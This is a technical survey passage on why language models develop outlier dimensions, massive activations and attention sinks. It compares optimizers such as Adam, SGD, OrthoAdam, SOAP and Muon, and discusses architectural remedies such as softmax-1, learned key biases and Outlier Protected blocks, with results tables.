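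de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a weak effect across many coordinates. They studied 12 language models, three of which are not transformers. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another on some sentences, and then measured the correlation on different sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

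One of those pairs was two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds. Their correlation was higher, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that models of the same architecture trained from different seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. If that rotation were completely random, rotating the axes should not lower the correlation.

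de Varda and colleagues obtained similar results when they compared the models' coordinates with human brain scans and with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone. In one set of scans, the correlation fell from 0.071 to 0.052 after rotation. But the original axes were also well short of the best alignment that any rotation could achieve, so the researchers call them "partially canonical". Cunningham and colleagues could easily have missed an effect this small, since they scored only 150 directions of each type.

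Outlier dimensions might account for part of the gap. Suppose one coordinate has 20 times the standard deviation of each of 1,279 others. After a random rotation, it contributes about 24% of the variance of every axis, which weakens each axis's correlation with anything else. Unless each coordinate is standardized before the rotation, the original axes would match other systems better than the rotated ones, even if most of the original axes had no meaning.

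## Comparing optimizers: Adam, SGD and rotated or matrix-based updates

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes the outliers but never trained a model with a different optimizer. Several groups have since done so and found that replacing Adam can remove the outliers from small models. But some models trained with other optimizers still have outliers, and some trained with Adam have almost none.

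### Why Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights θ a small distance against the gradient g, so that θ becomes θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Suppose we describe the weights in rotated axes, replacing θ with Qθ for some orthogonal matrix Q. The gradient rotates in the same way, and the step gives

Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg)

Plain SGD is rotationally equivariant, meaning that rotating the coordinates and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then rotating. SGD with momentum is too, because it replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients, and the average of rotated vectors is the rotated average.

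Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.78, −0.64) and Adam's step is proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, this step is proportional to (1.41, 0), so it changes only the first coordinate.

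Training usually starts from independent Gaussian weights, which favour no direction. If each normalization layer also has only one gain for the whole vector, and the arithmetic is exact, SGD is as likely to produce a network as any rotated copy of it. The residual stream may still develop a dominant direction, but that direction will almost certainly not lie on an axis, so the kurtosis should be about 3. A much higher value requires something that treats coordinates separately, such as Adam, a separate gain for each coordinate, or rounding.

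### Replacing Adam with SGD

Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which was practical only because the Adam run took less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

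Since the losses matched, the SGD model did not avoid outliers by learning less. It also had far more steps to develop them. The result is convincing for this model, but it does not establish Caples and Neuhaus's conclusion that Adam is the main cause of outliers in language models generally. They also do not explain how Adam's updates concentrate large values on a few coordinates.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Every model in the table has a single gain per normalization layer and a modified softmax.

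| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but keeps no running average of the gradient, so scaling each weight separately is enough to produce outliers here. SGD without momentum gave a much worse model, so that comparison alone would prove little. But SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity of all and a kurtosis of only 5.0, which shows that a model of this size can be good without outliers on the axes. This doesn't make SGD a practical replacement, because the SGD models trained for eight times as long.

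### OrthoAdam and softmax-1

Kaul and colleagues wanted Adam's speed without its preference for the coordinate axes. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, gives each parameter tensor a random orthogonal matrix Q, which stays fixed throughout training. At each step it does the following:

1. It rotates the gradient g to Qg.
2. It updates Adam's two running averages with Qg and computes Adam's step s from them.
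3. It rotates the step back to Qᵀs and applies it to the weights.

The 45-degree example above is one OrthoAdam step in two dimensions. OrthoAdam rotates only the optimizer's calculations, whereas Anthropic's experiments placed rotations inside the network.

Kaul and colleagues also changed the attention weights, to reduce attention to the first token. Their function, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

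weight_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …)

With softmax-1, the attention weights can sum to less than one, so a head can attend to almost nothing. If three tokens each have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.007.

The paper's headline figures show the effect of both changes together. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis on the first token fell from 1,657 to 3.1, and perplexity hardly changed. The paper also reports tests of each change separately at 130 million parameters. "First-token attention" in the table is the share of cases in which a head attends more to the first token than to any other.

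| Model | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | No | 514.9 | 141.5 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | No | 175.4 | 144.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 | No | Yes | 446.4 | 20.2 | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 | No | No | 435.0 | 170.0 | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 | Yes | No | 208.2 | 181.2 | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | No | Yes | 435.8 | 169.5 | 10.3% |
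| Llama 2 | Yes | Yes | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.7% |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mostly affected the first token and OrthoAdam mostly affected the others. With softmax-1 alone, the largest value on the first token fell from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 on other tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a softmax of this kind as removing the attention sink but leaving massive activations in place. In this GPT-2 model, though, the remaining large values were mainly in an outlier dimension that was large on all tokens.

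The effects of OrthoAdam and softmax-1 are harder to separate in the Llama 2 results. OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing, but adding it to softmax-1 cut the kurtosis on ordinary tokens from 181 to 7. The two models with ordinary softmax are remarkably similar, given that they were trained separately with different optimizers, so this result needs to be replicated. If it holds, changing the optimizer does not always remove outliers, even on ordinary tokens.

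It is also puzzling that ordinary softmax affects the kurtosis under OrthoAdam. Rotating the stream and the weights together leaves the attention scores unchanged, so softmax has no preferred axis. It could make the first token's vector very long, but some other part of training must concentrate that length along an axis. The cause may be rounding, or OrthoAdam's rotations may not mix the coordinates thoroughly enough.

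A dominant direction can remain even when kurtosis is low. With softmax-1 in place, OrthoAdam reduced the largest value on ordinary GPT-2 tokens from 968 to 262. If the stream has 768 coordinates, as is usual for GPT-2 at this size, a random rotation would spread a single value of 968 into values of about 35 per coordinate, with the largest around 115. The observed maximum of 262 is higher, so the vectors probably did not get shorter. OrthoAdam seems to have spread their length over more coordinates, as removing a privileged basis would.

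Normalization gains can also produce outliers. In a shorter set of training runs with softmax-1, OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with one gain per normalization layer, but 381 with a separate gain for each coordinate. Adam with separate gains gave 230. Even plain gradient descent can treat axes unequally through gains. If a coordinate has gain g and the next matrix multiplies it by w, a small step changes the product gw at a rate proportional to g² + w². Coordinates where g and w are already large therefore change faster, and small differences could grow.

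### The Outlier Protected block

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024) describes ways to reduce outliers while still using Adam. He, Noci and colleagues first trained 130-million-parameter models with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm without gains. All developed outliers, and the version without gains had the highest kurtosis. Outliers can therefore form with Adam even without separate gains, which agrees with Anthropic's result for a single gain.

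They then removed normalization from the blocks altogether. Their Outlier Protected block replaces its main benefits with three changes:

- It multiplies each block's output by a factor below one, proportional to 1/√L for a network with L layers, so that early in training no block changes the stream too much.
- It limits the size of attention scores, usually by normalizing the queries and keys, so that heads don't put all their weight on one token and make training unstable.
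- It optionally rescales the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function.

A 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.9 with either Outlier Protected or standard pre-norm blocks. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm blocks but peaked below 10 with Outlier Protected blocks, at about the same loss. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 6 billion tokens, very few for its size, but at 1.2 billion parameters the reduction in kurtosis lasted through 90 billion tokens.

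These kurtosis figures from He et al. are not comparable with those of Kaul et al. To compute them, He et al. first take the RMS of each coordinate over all tokens, s_j, and then divide the mean of s_j⁴ by the square of the mean of s_j². The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and d, the number of coordinates, if all but one are zero.

He and colleagues link outliers to signal propagation, the study of how similarities between inputs change from layer to layer. In many transformers, the vectors of different tokens become more alike with depth. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that its mean squared entry is 1. Then

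n²d · kurtosis + Σ(i≠j) (XᵀX)_ij² = Σ(a,b) (XXᵀ)_ab²

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens are. It is about nd² if their vectors are at right angles and n²d² if they are identical. The first term on the left measures how unequal the coordinates are, and the second measures how strongly they correlate. When tokens become very similar, at least one of these terms must grow.

If two tokens both have the vector (1.41, 0), the kurtosis is 2 and the second term is zero, so the left-hand side is 4 · 2 · 2 = 16. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, to (1, 1), lowers the kurtosis to 1 and the first term to 8. The coordinates are now correlated, and the second term supplies the other 8. Rotation does not change XXᵀ, so the tokens are as similar as before. Similar tokens therefore allow large outliers but do not determine whether those outliers lie on an axis.

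The measurements suggest that Adam often puts them there. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, one early layer's kurtosis peaked above 1,000, and the average similarity between its tokens peaked above 0.8 at about the same point in training. Shrinking the blocks' outputs reduced both. He et al. report that the link between kurtosis and token similarity depends on whether the optimizer scales each weight separately, as expected from the equation.

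### Reducing Adam's adaptivity

Changing Adam's settings gives further evidence that scaling each parameter separately matters. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step becomes roughly −ηm/ε, the same as SGD with momentum. He and colleagues found that raising ε reduced outliers, as did lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003. The lower learning rate did not slow training in their 130-million-parameter models. In the 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ brought the peak kurtosis below 10 but made training much slower.

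They also tested SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes. SOAP's rotations follow the main directions of each weight matrix's recent gradients, whereas OrthoAdam's are random and fixed. The comparison below uses a 125-million-parameter model with the same learning rate and ε throughout. Gated attention is an earlier design for reducing outliers, in which a learned gate can shrink a head's output.

| Block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW (8-bit) | Perplexity, SOAP (8-bit) |
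|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 (59.0) | 14.80 (16.43) |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 (17.04) | 14.65 (15.64) |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 (15.60) | 14.71 (14.87) |

Changing only the optimizer divided the pre-norm model's kurtosis by 12, changing only the block divided it by 5, and changing both divided it by 51. SOAP also gave a better model in every row, so poor convergence cannot explain the lower kurtosis. He et al. suggest that extreme outliers arise when normalization layers interact with optimizers that scale each weight separately. These results fit that view, but gates weaken the optimizer's effect considerably. With a lower learning rate and dropout, gated attention had a kurtosis of only 4.5 under AdamW.

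### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

SOAP and similar optimizers take more memory and computation than Adam. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, needs less of both than they do and works on whole weight matrices. It factors the averaged gradient matrix into UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal directions and Σ contains the strength of each, and updates the weights with UVᵀ. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as normalizing the matrix and Adam as normalizing each entry. Muon is rotationally equivariant, because multiplying the gradient by a rotation R changes the update from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ.

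*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines Muon with two other changes. The first is to give every normalization layer a single gain. The second is to add two learned matrices that stop outliers in the embeddings, the token vectors at the start of the network, from spreading. The embeddings are still trained with Adam because using Muon for them would slow training. One matrix mixes the embeddings' coordinates before the first block, and the other mixes coordinates before the final prediction. Both matrices are folded into neighbouring weights after training.

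The table gives results for a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model after 100 billion training tokens. The 4-bit figures are for quantized weights, activations, and stored keys and values.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon, including embeddings | 361 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
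| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single gain | 67 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, embedding projection | 703 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Muon in its usual form, with Adam for the embeddings, lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using Muon for the embeddings too lowered it by 80%, so the few weights left to Adam seem to matter a great deal. Using a single gain made the biggest difference of any individual addition, but only the full combination kept excess kurtosis near zero throughout training.

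Park and colleagues did not report results for Adam with a single gain and the embedding projection, so the table doesn't show how much Muon contributes to the final result. The learning rates also differed, at 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. These rates are not directly comparable, because the two optimizers normalize their steps differently, but a high learning rate for Adam could have enlarged its outliers.

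Two models were then trained on one trillion tokens, one with the full combination and one with Adam. Excess kurtosis stayed low with the full combination. Quantized to 4 bits, that model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for the Adam model. Without quantization, the Adam model was slightly ahead, at 45.9 to 44.4. Training with the full combination took about 2% longer than with Adam. This is good evidence that a model of this size can be capable without outliers on the axes, even after long training.

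### Newer measurements of Muon

Muon has since become common in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and notes that embeddings and output layers are usually still trained with AdamW. This setup resembles the version of Muon that barely reduced kurtosis in Park and colleagues' test, so a model trained with Muon may still have outliers.

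*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six tuned optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It measured outliers as the ratio of a vector's largest absolute value to its median absolute value, at the input to the last linear layer before the prediction. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest. Shampoo also works on whole matrices, and SOAP takes its rotated axes from Shampoo, so this result conflicts with the idea that matrix-based and rotated optimizers reliably prevent outliers. However, He and colleagues found that differences between architectures were smallest near the output, so measuring only there may miss what happens in earlier layers.

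Vlassis and colleagues also found that outliers did not predict damage from quantization. They chose checkpoints with equal loss and reduced weights and activations to 4 bits. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy after quantization was 62.5% for AdamW, 63.9% for Shampoo and 47.8% for Muon. Most of the error at each layer came from earlier layers, and Muon's linear layers amplified it the most. Good performance after quantization is therefore weak evidence that an optimizer prevents outliers.

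Other measurements from 2026 suggest that Muon spreads activations more evenly, but they concern different properties. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that activations are much sparser in AdamW-trained models than in Muon-trained ones. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) finds that the top few directions account for less of the variation in activations in a Muon-trained GPT-2 Medium. That measure doesn't change under rotation, so it can't show whether the variation is concentrated on particular axes. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) measured kurtosis directly, but after fine-tuning. Kurtosis was lower with Muon than with Adam on four of eight tasks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. Large differences would be surprising because fine-tuning starts from an already trained model.

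### How much of the effect is due to Adam?

*S2D* (2026) calls the size of outliers a preventable artifact of AdamW. The experiments support the claim that it is preventable, at least in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but not that AdamW is the only cause.

Adam is not necessary for high kurtosis, since OrthoAdam also produced it when the model had separate gains. The Muon model with a kurtosis of 361 is weaker evidence, because AdamW often still trains the gains in such models. Adam is also not sufficient for extreme outliers. Outlier Protected blocks trained with AdamW had few of them, Qiu and colleagues obtained much smaller activations with Adam by changing the architecture, and none of Ahmadian and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW had an outlier dimension above their threshold. In an ordinary pre-norm network, however, Adam can produce outliers on the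 axes even without separate gains. It may also help maintain them, since McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, find that AdamW's scaling sustains large coordinates against weight decay.

Adam is therefore a major contributor, but its effect depends on the architecture. The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons with SGD, which change little besides the optimizer and the length of training, but the largest of those models had only 130 million parameters. The experiments at 1.4 billion parameters are more realistic but change several things at once. The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because He and colleagues and Vlassis and colleagues both found that raising it increases outliers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that the AdamW baselines in optimizer studies are often poorly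 tuned. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model with Adam, a single gain and the embedding projection, at several learning rates, would give a much better estimate of Adam's own contribution.

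## Massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B and the attention sink

In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models, running Adam's calculations in a rotated basis mostly affected ordinary tokens, while changing the softmax mostly affected the first token. Most models have their massive activations at the first token, and these activations are closely connected to attention. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them and worked out their properties in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, mainly using Llama 2 7B and 13B.

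### Four values in forty thousand

Sun and colleagues call a value in the residual stream a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, the residual stream at a middle layer contains about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive activations. In one example, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

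All four massive activations lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Two are on the first token, whatever word it is, and two are on the first full stop or newline. A text with no full stop or newline has only the two on the first token. In Llama 2 13B the coordinates are 2100 and 4743, and only the first token has massive activations. In Mixtral 8x7B, where the largest value reaches about 7,000, massive activations also occur on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

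Later models mostly follow this pattern. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds the large values on the first token and the first full stop even in models where most layers replace softmax attention with a linear version that takes less compute. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also finds them on words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models.

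The massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and shrink in the last two layers. The norm on ordinary tokens instead grows gradually. In some other models, including Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations accumulate over many layers.

The massive activations depend very little on the text. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest activation by magnitude in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the average's magnitude, compared with only about 1% in Llama 2 13B. An activation near the median averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the average itself.

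Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier dimensions, using nearly the same definition as Dettmers and colleagues. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of these dimensions had massive activations.

### Zero against average

To test whether the model needs these values, Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their averages at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the network run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

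| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations leaves both models no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on these tasks. Zeroing the same number of values near the median did no harm, but those values are already almost zero, as with the random controls for BERT. Setting the massive activations to their averages removes any information they carry about the particular text, and this does not reduce performance. Performance therefore depends on the values being large but not on how they vary. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as a fixed bias, like the constant b in a linear layer Wx + b.

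Only the size of the bias is fixed. The averages were assigned to the tokens where the model had already produced massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, these can include the first full stop, whose position depends on the text.

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a wider range of models, with a start-of-text token before each input. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text.

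| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

In all six models, replacing the massive activations with their average works as well as keeping the real values, so their constancy seems general. The collapse after removing them does not seem general, since OPT performs just as well without them. Owen and colleagues could not find a property that reliably separates the models that collapse from those that don't.

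### A constant inside attention

Normalization can turn a token with two huge values into a nearly constant vector. With values of 2,557 and −1,507, the vector's norm is about 2,968 and its RMS about 46. RMSNorm with gains of one then gives 55 and −32 in these two coordinates and shrinks an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004, so almost nothing about the original word remains. If the two large values rise or fall together, normalization cancels that change too. The token's key and value in the next attention block are therefore nearly the same for every text.

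From layer 3 of Llama 2 7B onwards, most attention goes to the tokens with massive activations. Most other attention scores are negative, but scores with these tokens' keys are slightly positive, which is enough for them to dominate the softmax. Sun and colleagues split the attention output at each position into two sums:

output = Σ(massive tokens) p_i v_i + Σ(other tokens) p_i v_i

where p_i is the attention weight on token i and v_i is its value. The first sum was nearly identical at all later positions, and very similar across texts in the same layer. It works as a constant vector that the attention block adds to the stream, although the architecture has no parameter for one.

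This mechanism doesn't require the large values to lie on coordinate axes, since rotating the stream and the weights together would leave the token's key and value unchanged.

### Training with an explicit bias

If models grow massive activations in order to have such a constant, supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues gave every attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key k′ and value v′, which belong to no token. With s′ for the score of the query with k′, the head's output becomes

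(exp(s′) v′ + Σ exp(s_j) v_j) / (exp(s′) + Σ exp(s_j))

After about two billion tokens of training, the model with the extra key predicted held-out text as well as a standard one and had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer. A model with a learned token at the start of every text still had massive activations.

Several simpler versions also left the massive activations in place, including adding only a constant value vector to the output and fixing k′ and v′ at zero, which gives the softmax-1 function that Kaul and colleagues used. With k′ at zero, the extra score is always zero, so a head can give the text almost no attention only by pushing every other score far below zero. A learned key lets the head raise the extra score instead.

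The remedy has not worked in every model. Owen and colleagues confirmed that it shrinks massive activations in GPT-2, but accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning was lower throughout training. It failed in a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the extra keys and values and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start-of-text token. It is unclear why, but the start token alone can't explain the difference between the models, because the GPT-2 models had one too.

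### Dropping the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had already found that models attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, and called these tokens attention sinks. They were trying to run models on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the obvious way to limit memory is to keep only the most recent ones. The table shows perplexity on long books when the number of stored tokens is fixed and some of them are the first tokens of the text.

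| First tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT 7B | Falcon 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |

Llama 2 7B breaks down when the first tokens are dropped from its context, even if more than 4,000 recent tokens remain. Falcon and Pythia get worse but still work. StreamingLLM therefore keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones, and it ran models stably on up to four million tokens. This doesn't extend the models' usable context, because StreamingLLM discards everything between the first four tokens and the recent ones.

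The collapse follows from the softmax. Suppose the first token has a score of 9 and 1,000 other tokens have scores of 0. The first token's weight is 0.89, and the other weights sum to 0.11. If we delete the first token, the other weights sum to 1, so their contribution to the output becomes nine times larger, and later layers were never trained on such outputs.

The attention sink hardly depends on which tokens come first. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with newlines in Llama 2 13B, perplexity was 5.60, compared with 5.40 with the original tokens and 5,158 with none. Newlines would be a poor choice for this test in the 7B model, because they can have massive activations of their own there. In the 13B model, only the first position has massive activations.

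Xiao and colleagues suggest that heads put surplus attention on the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. Others have proposed explanations for why these attention sinks are useful.

### Heads with nothing to do

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, propose that a head uses a sink to leave the stream almost unchanged. A head has to attend to some token even when the text contains nothing relevant to it, but if that token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. One BERT head they examined put nearly all its attention on separators, full stops and commas, which had small values. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two late layers fell on the same kinds of token.

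This account also explains why the activations become so large. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so there is always a gradient toward a wider gap between scores. Making the other weights ten times smaller requires the gap to grow by another 2.3. Because normalization limits the inputs to attention, an earlier feed-forward block must write a very large value to produce a wide gap.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by letting attention weights be exactly zero. Their clipped softmax replaces each weight p with 1.03p − 0.03, or with zero if the result is negative, so any weight under about 0.029 becomes zero. A head reading 128 tokens can then output zero by spreading its attention evenly, since each weight would be about 0.008.

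In BERT, clipping the softmax so that attention weights could reach exactly zero reduced the largest value in the attention layers' output from 735 to 21.5 and slightly improved perplexity, from 4.49 to 4.39. Letting weights reach exactly one instead had no effect, so the improvement came from the zeros. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, however, clipping raised average kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728 and worsened perplexity, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. Their other remedy, gated attention, which He and colleagues later tested, worked in both models.

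Trained language models provide more direct evidence. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but is active on GitHub text, where the model's predictions depend strongly on that head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any one head with a strong sink barely changes MMLU scores in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

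*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value to zero in every head of two models and found a negligible loss in performance. Zeroing the massive activations, as Sun and colleagues did, changes the token's key as well as its value. Together, these results suggest that the damage Sun and colleagues found probably came from losing the place where heads put unneeded attention rather than from losing the constant vector.

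### A bias on the keys

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) separated the key from the value by training Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. They count a head as having a sink if a position gets more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. All the models in the table had almost the same loss.

| Added to each head | Heads with a sink on the added key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Massive activations |
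|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.2% | Yes |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes |

Adding a learned key to attention removes both the sink on the first token and the massive activations, even if the value paired with it is fixed at zero and so adds nothing to the output. Adding only a learned value has no such effect. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the sink as a key bias that stores surplus attention. When they fixed the added value at a large size instead of zero, the sink returned to the first token. Many more heads used a sink when the model had a built-in one, which suggests that turning a real token into a sink has a drawback.

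In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it high attention scores. Its value vector is small.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so that the weights no longer had to sum to one. Sinks and massive activations both disappeared. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, 30% of heads had a sink. The requirement to sum to one therefore matters more than the exponential function. In models with one billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

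### A brake on mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. In a simplified layer that moves every vector halfway to their mean, the differences between tokens halve each time, and about a thousandth remains after ten layers. If a sink with a value of zero takes 90% of the attention, the differences shrink by only about 9% per layer relative to the mean, and about 39% remains after ten layers.

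They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured the effect on other tokens. The effect spread much further when they removed the start-of-text token. This is weak support, because removing the token gives the model input far from what it was trained on. One of their own models was always trained with a start token, and removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

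A better test varied the context length, the number of tokens a model reads at once during training. Longer contexts should cause more mixing and so require more sinks. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and became much more common at longer ones. All the models were trained on the same total number of tokens and reached similar losses. The no-operation account does not obviously predict this result, since a head can have nothing useful to add in a short text too. But in a short context the first token is more often relevant to its neighbours, which might make it less suitable as a sink.

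Barbero and colleagues also predicted stronger sinks in larger models. The share of heads giving the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. These results fit the prediction, but larger models may just have more heads that are idle on any given text.

### How the accounts fit together

These accounts are mostly compatible. The no-operation account concerns what a head achieves by attending to a sink, the key-bias account concerns which parameters make that possible, and the over-mixing account concerns why a deep network benefits. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector has the smallest norm.

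If a sink lets a head do nothing, its value must be near zero, but a sink that limits mixing can have a large value, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both types in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In the early and middle layers, the sinks' values were less than a fifth of the usual size, and zeroing them changed little. In deeper layers, many sinks had values of normal size and sent nearly the same update to the whole image, and removing that update changed the result. The no-operation account therefore can't explain every sink, at least in image models.

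*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the over-mixing account to massive activations, arguing that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens and that massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. A vector with a norm near 3,000 hardly changes direction when a block adds an output of ordinary size, so the sink token's vector can stay nearly the same through many layers.

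## How massive activations form, and whether attention sinks need them

In most trained pre-norm models, massive activations and attention sinks occur on the same tokens, and removing the activations can remove the sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, traces how the activations lead to the sinks in Llama and Qwen models. It then describes models trained with changes that shrink the activations but leave the sinks in place.

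### Rise, plateau and fall

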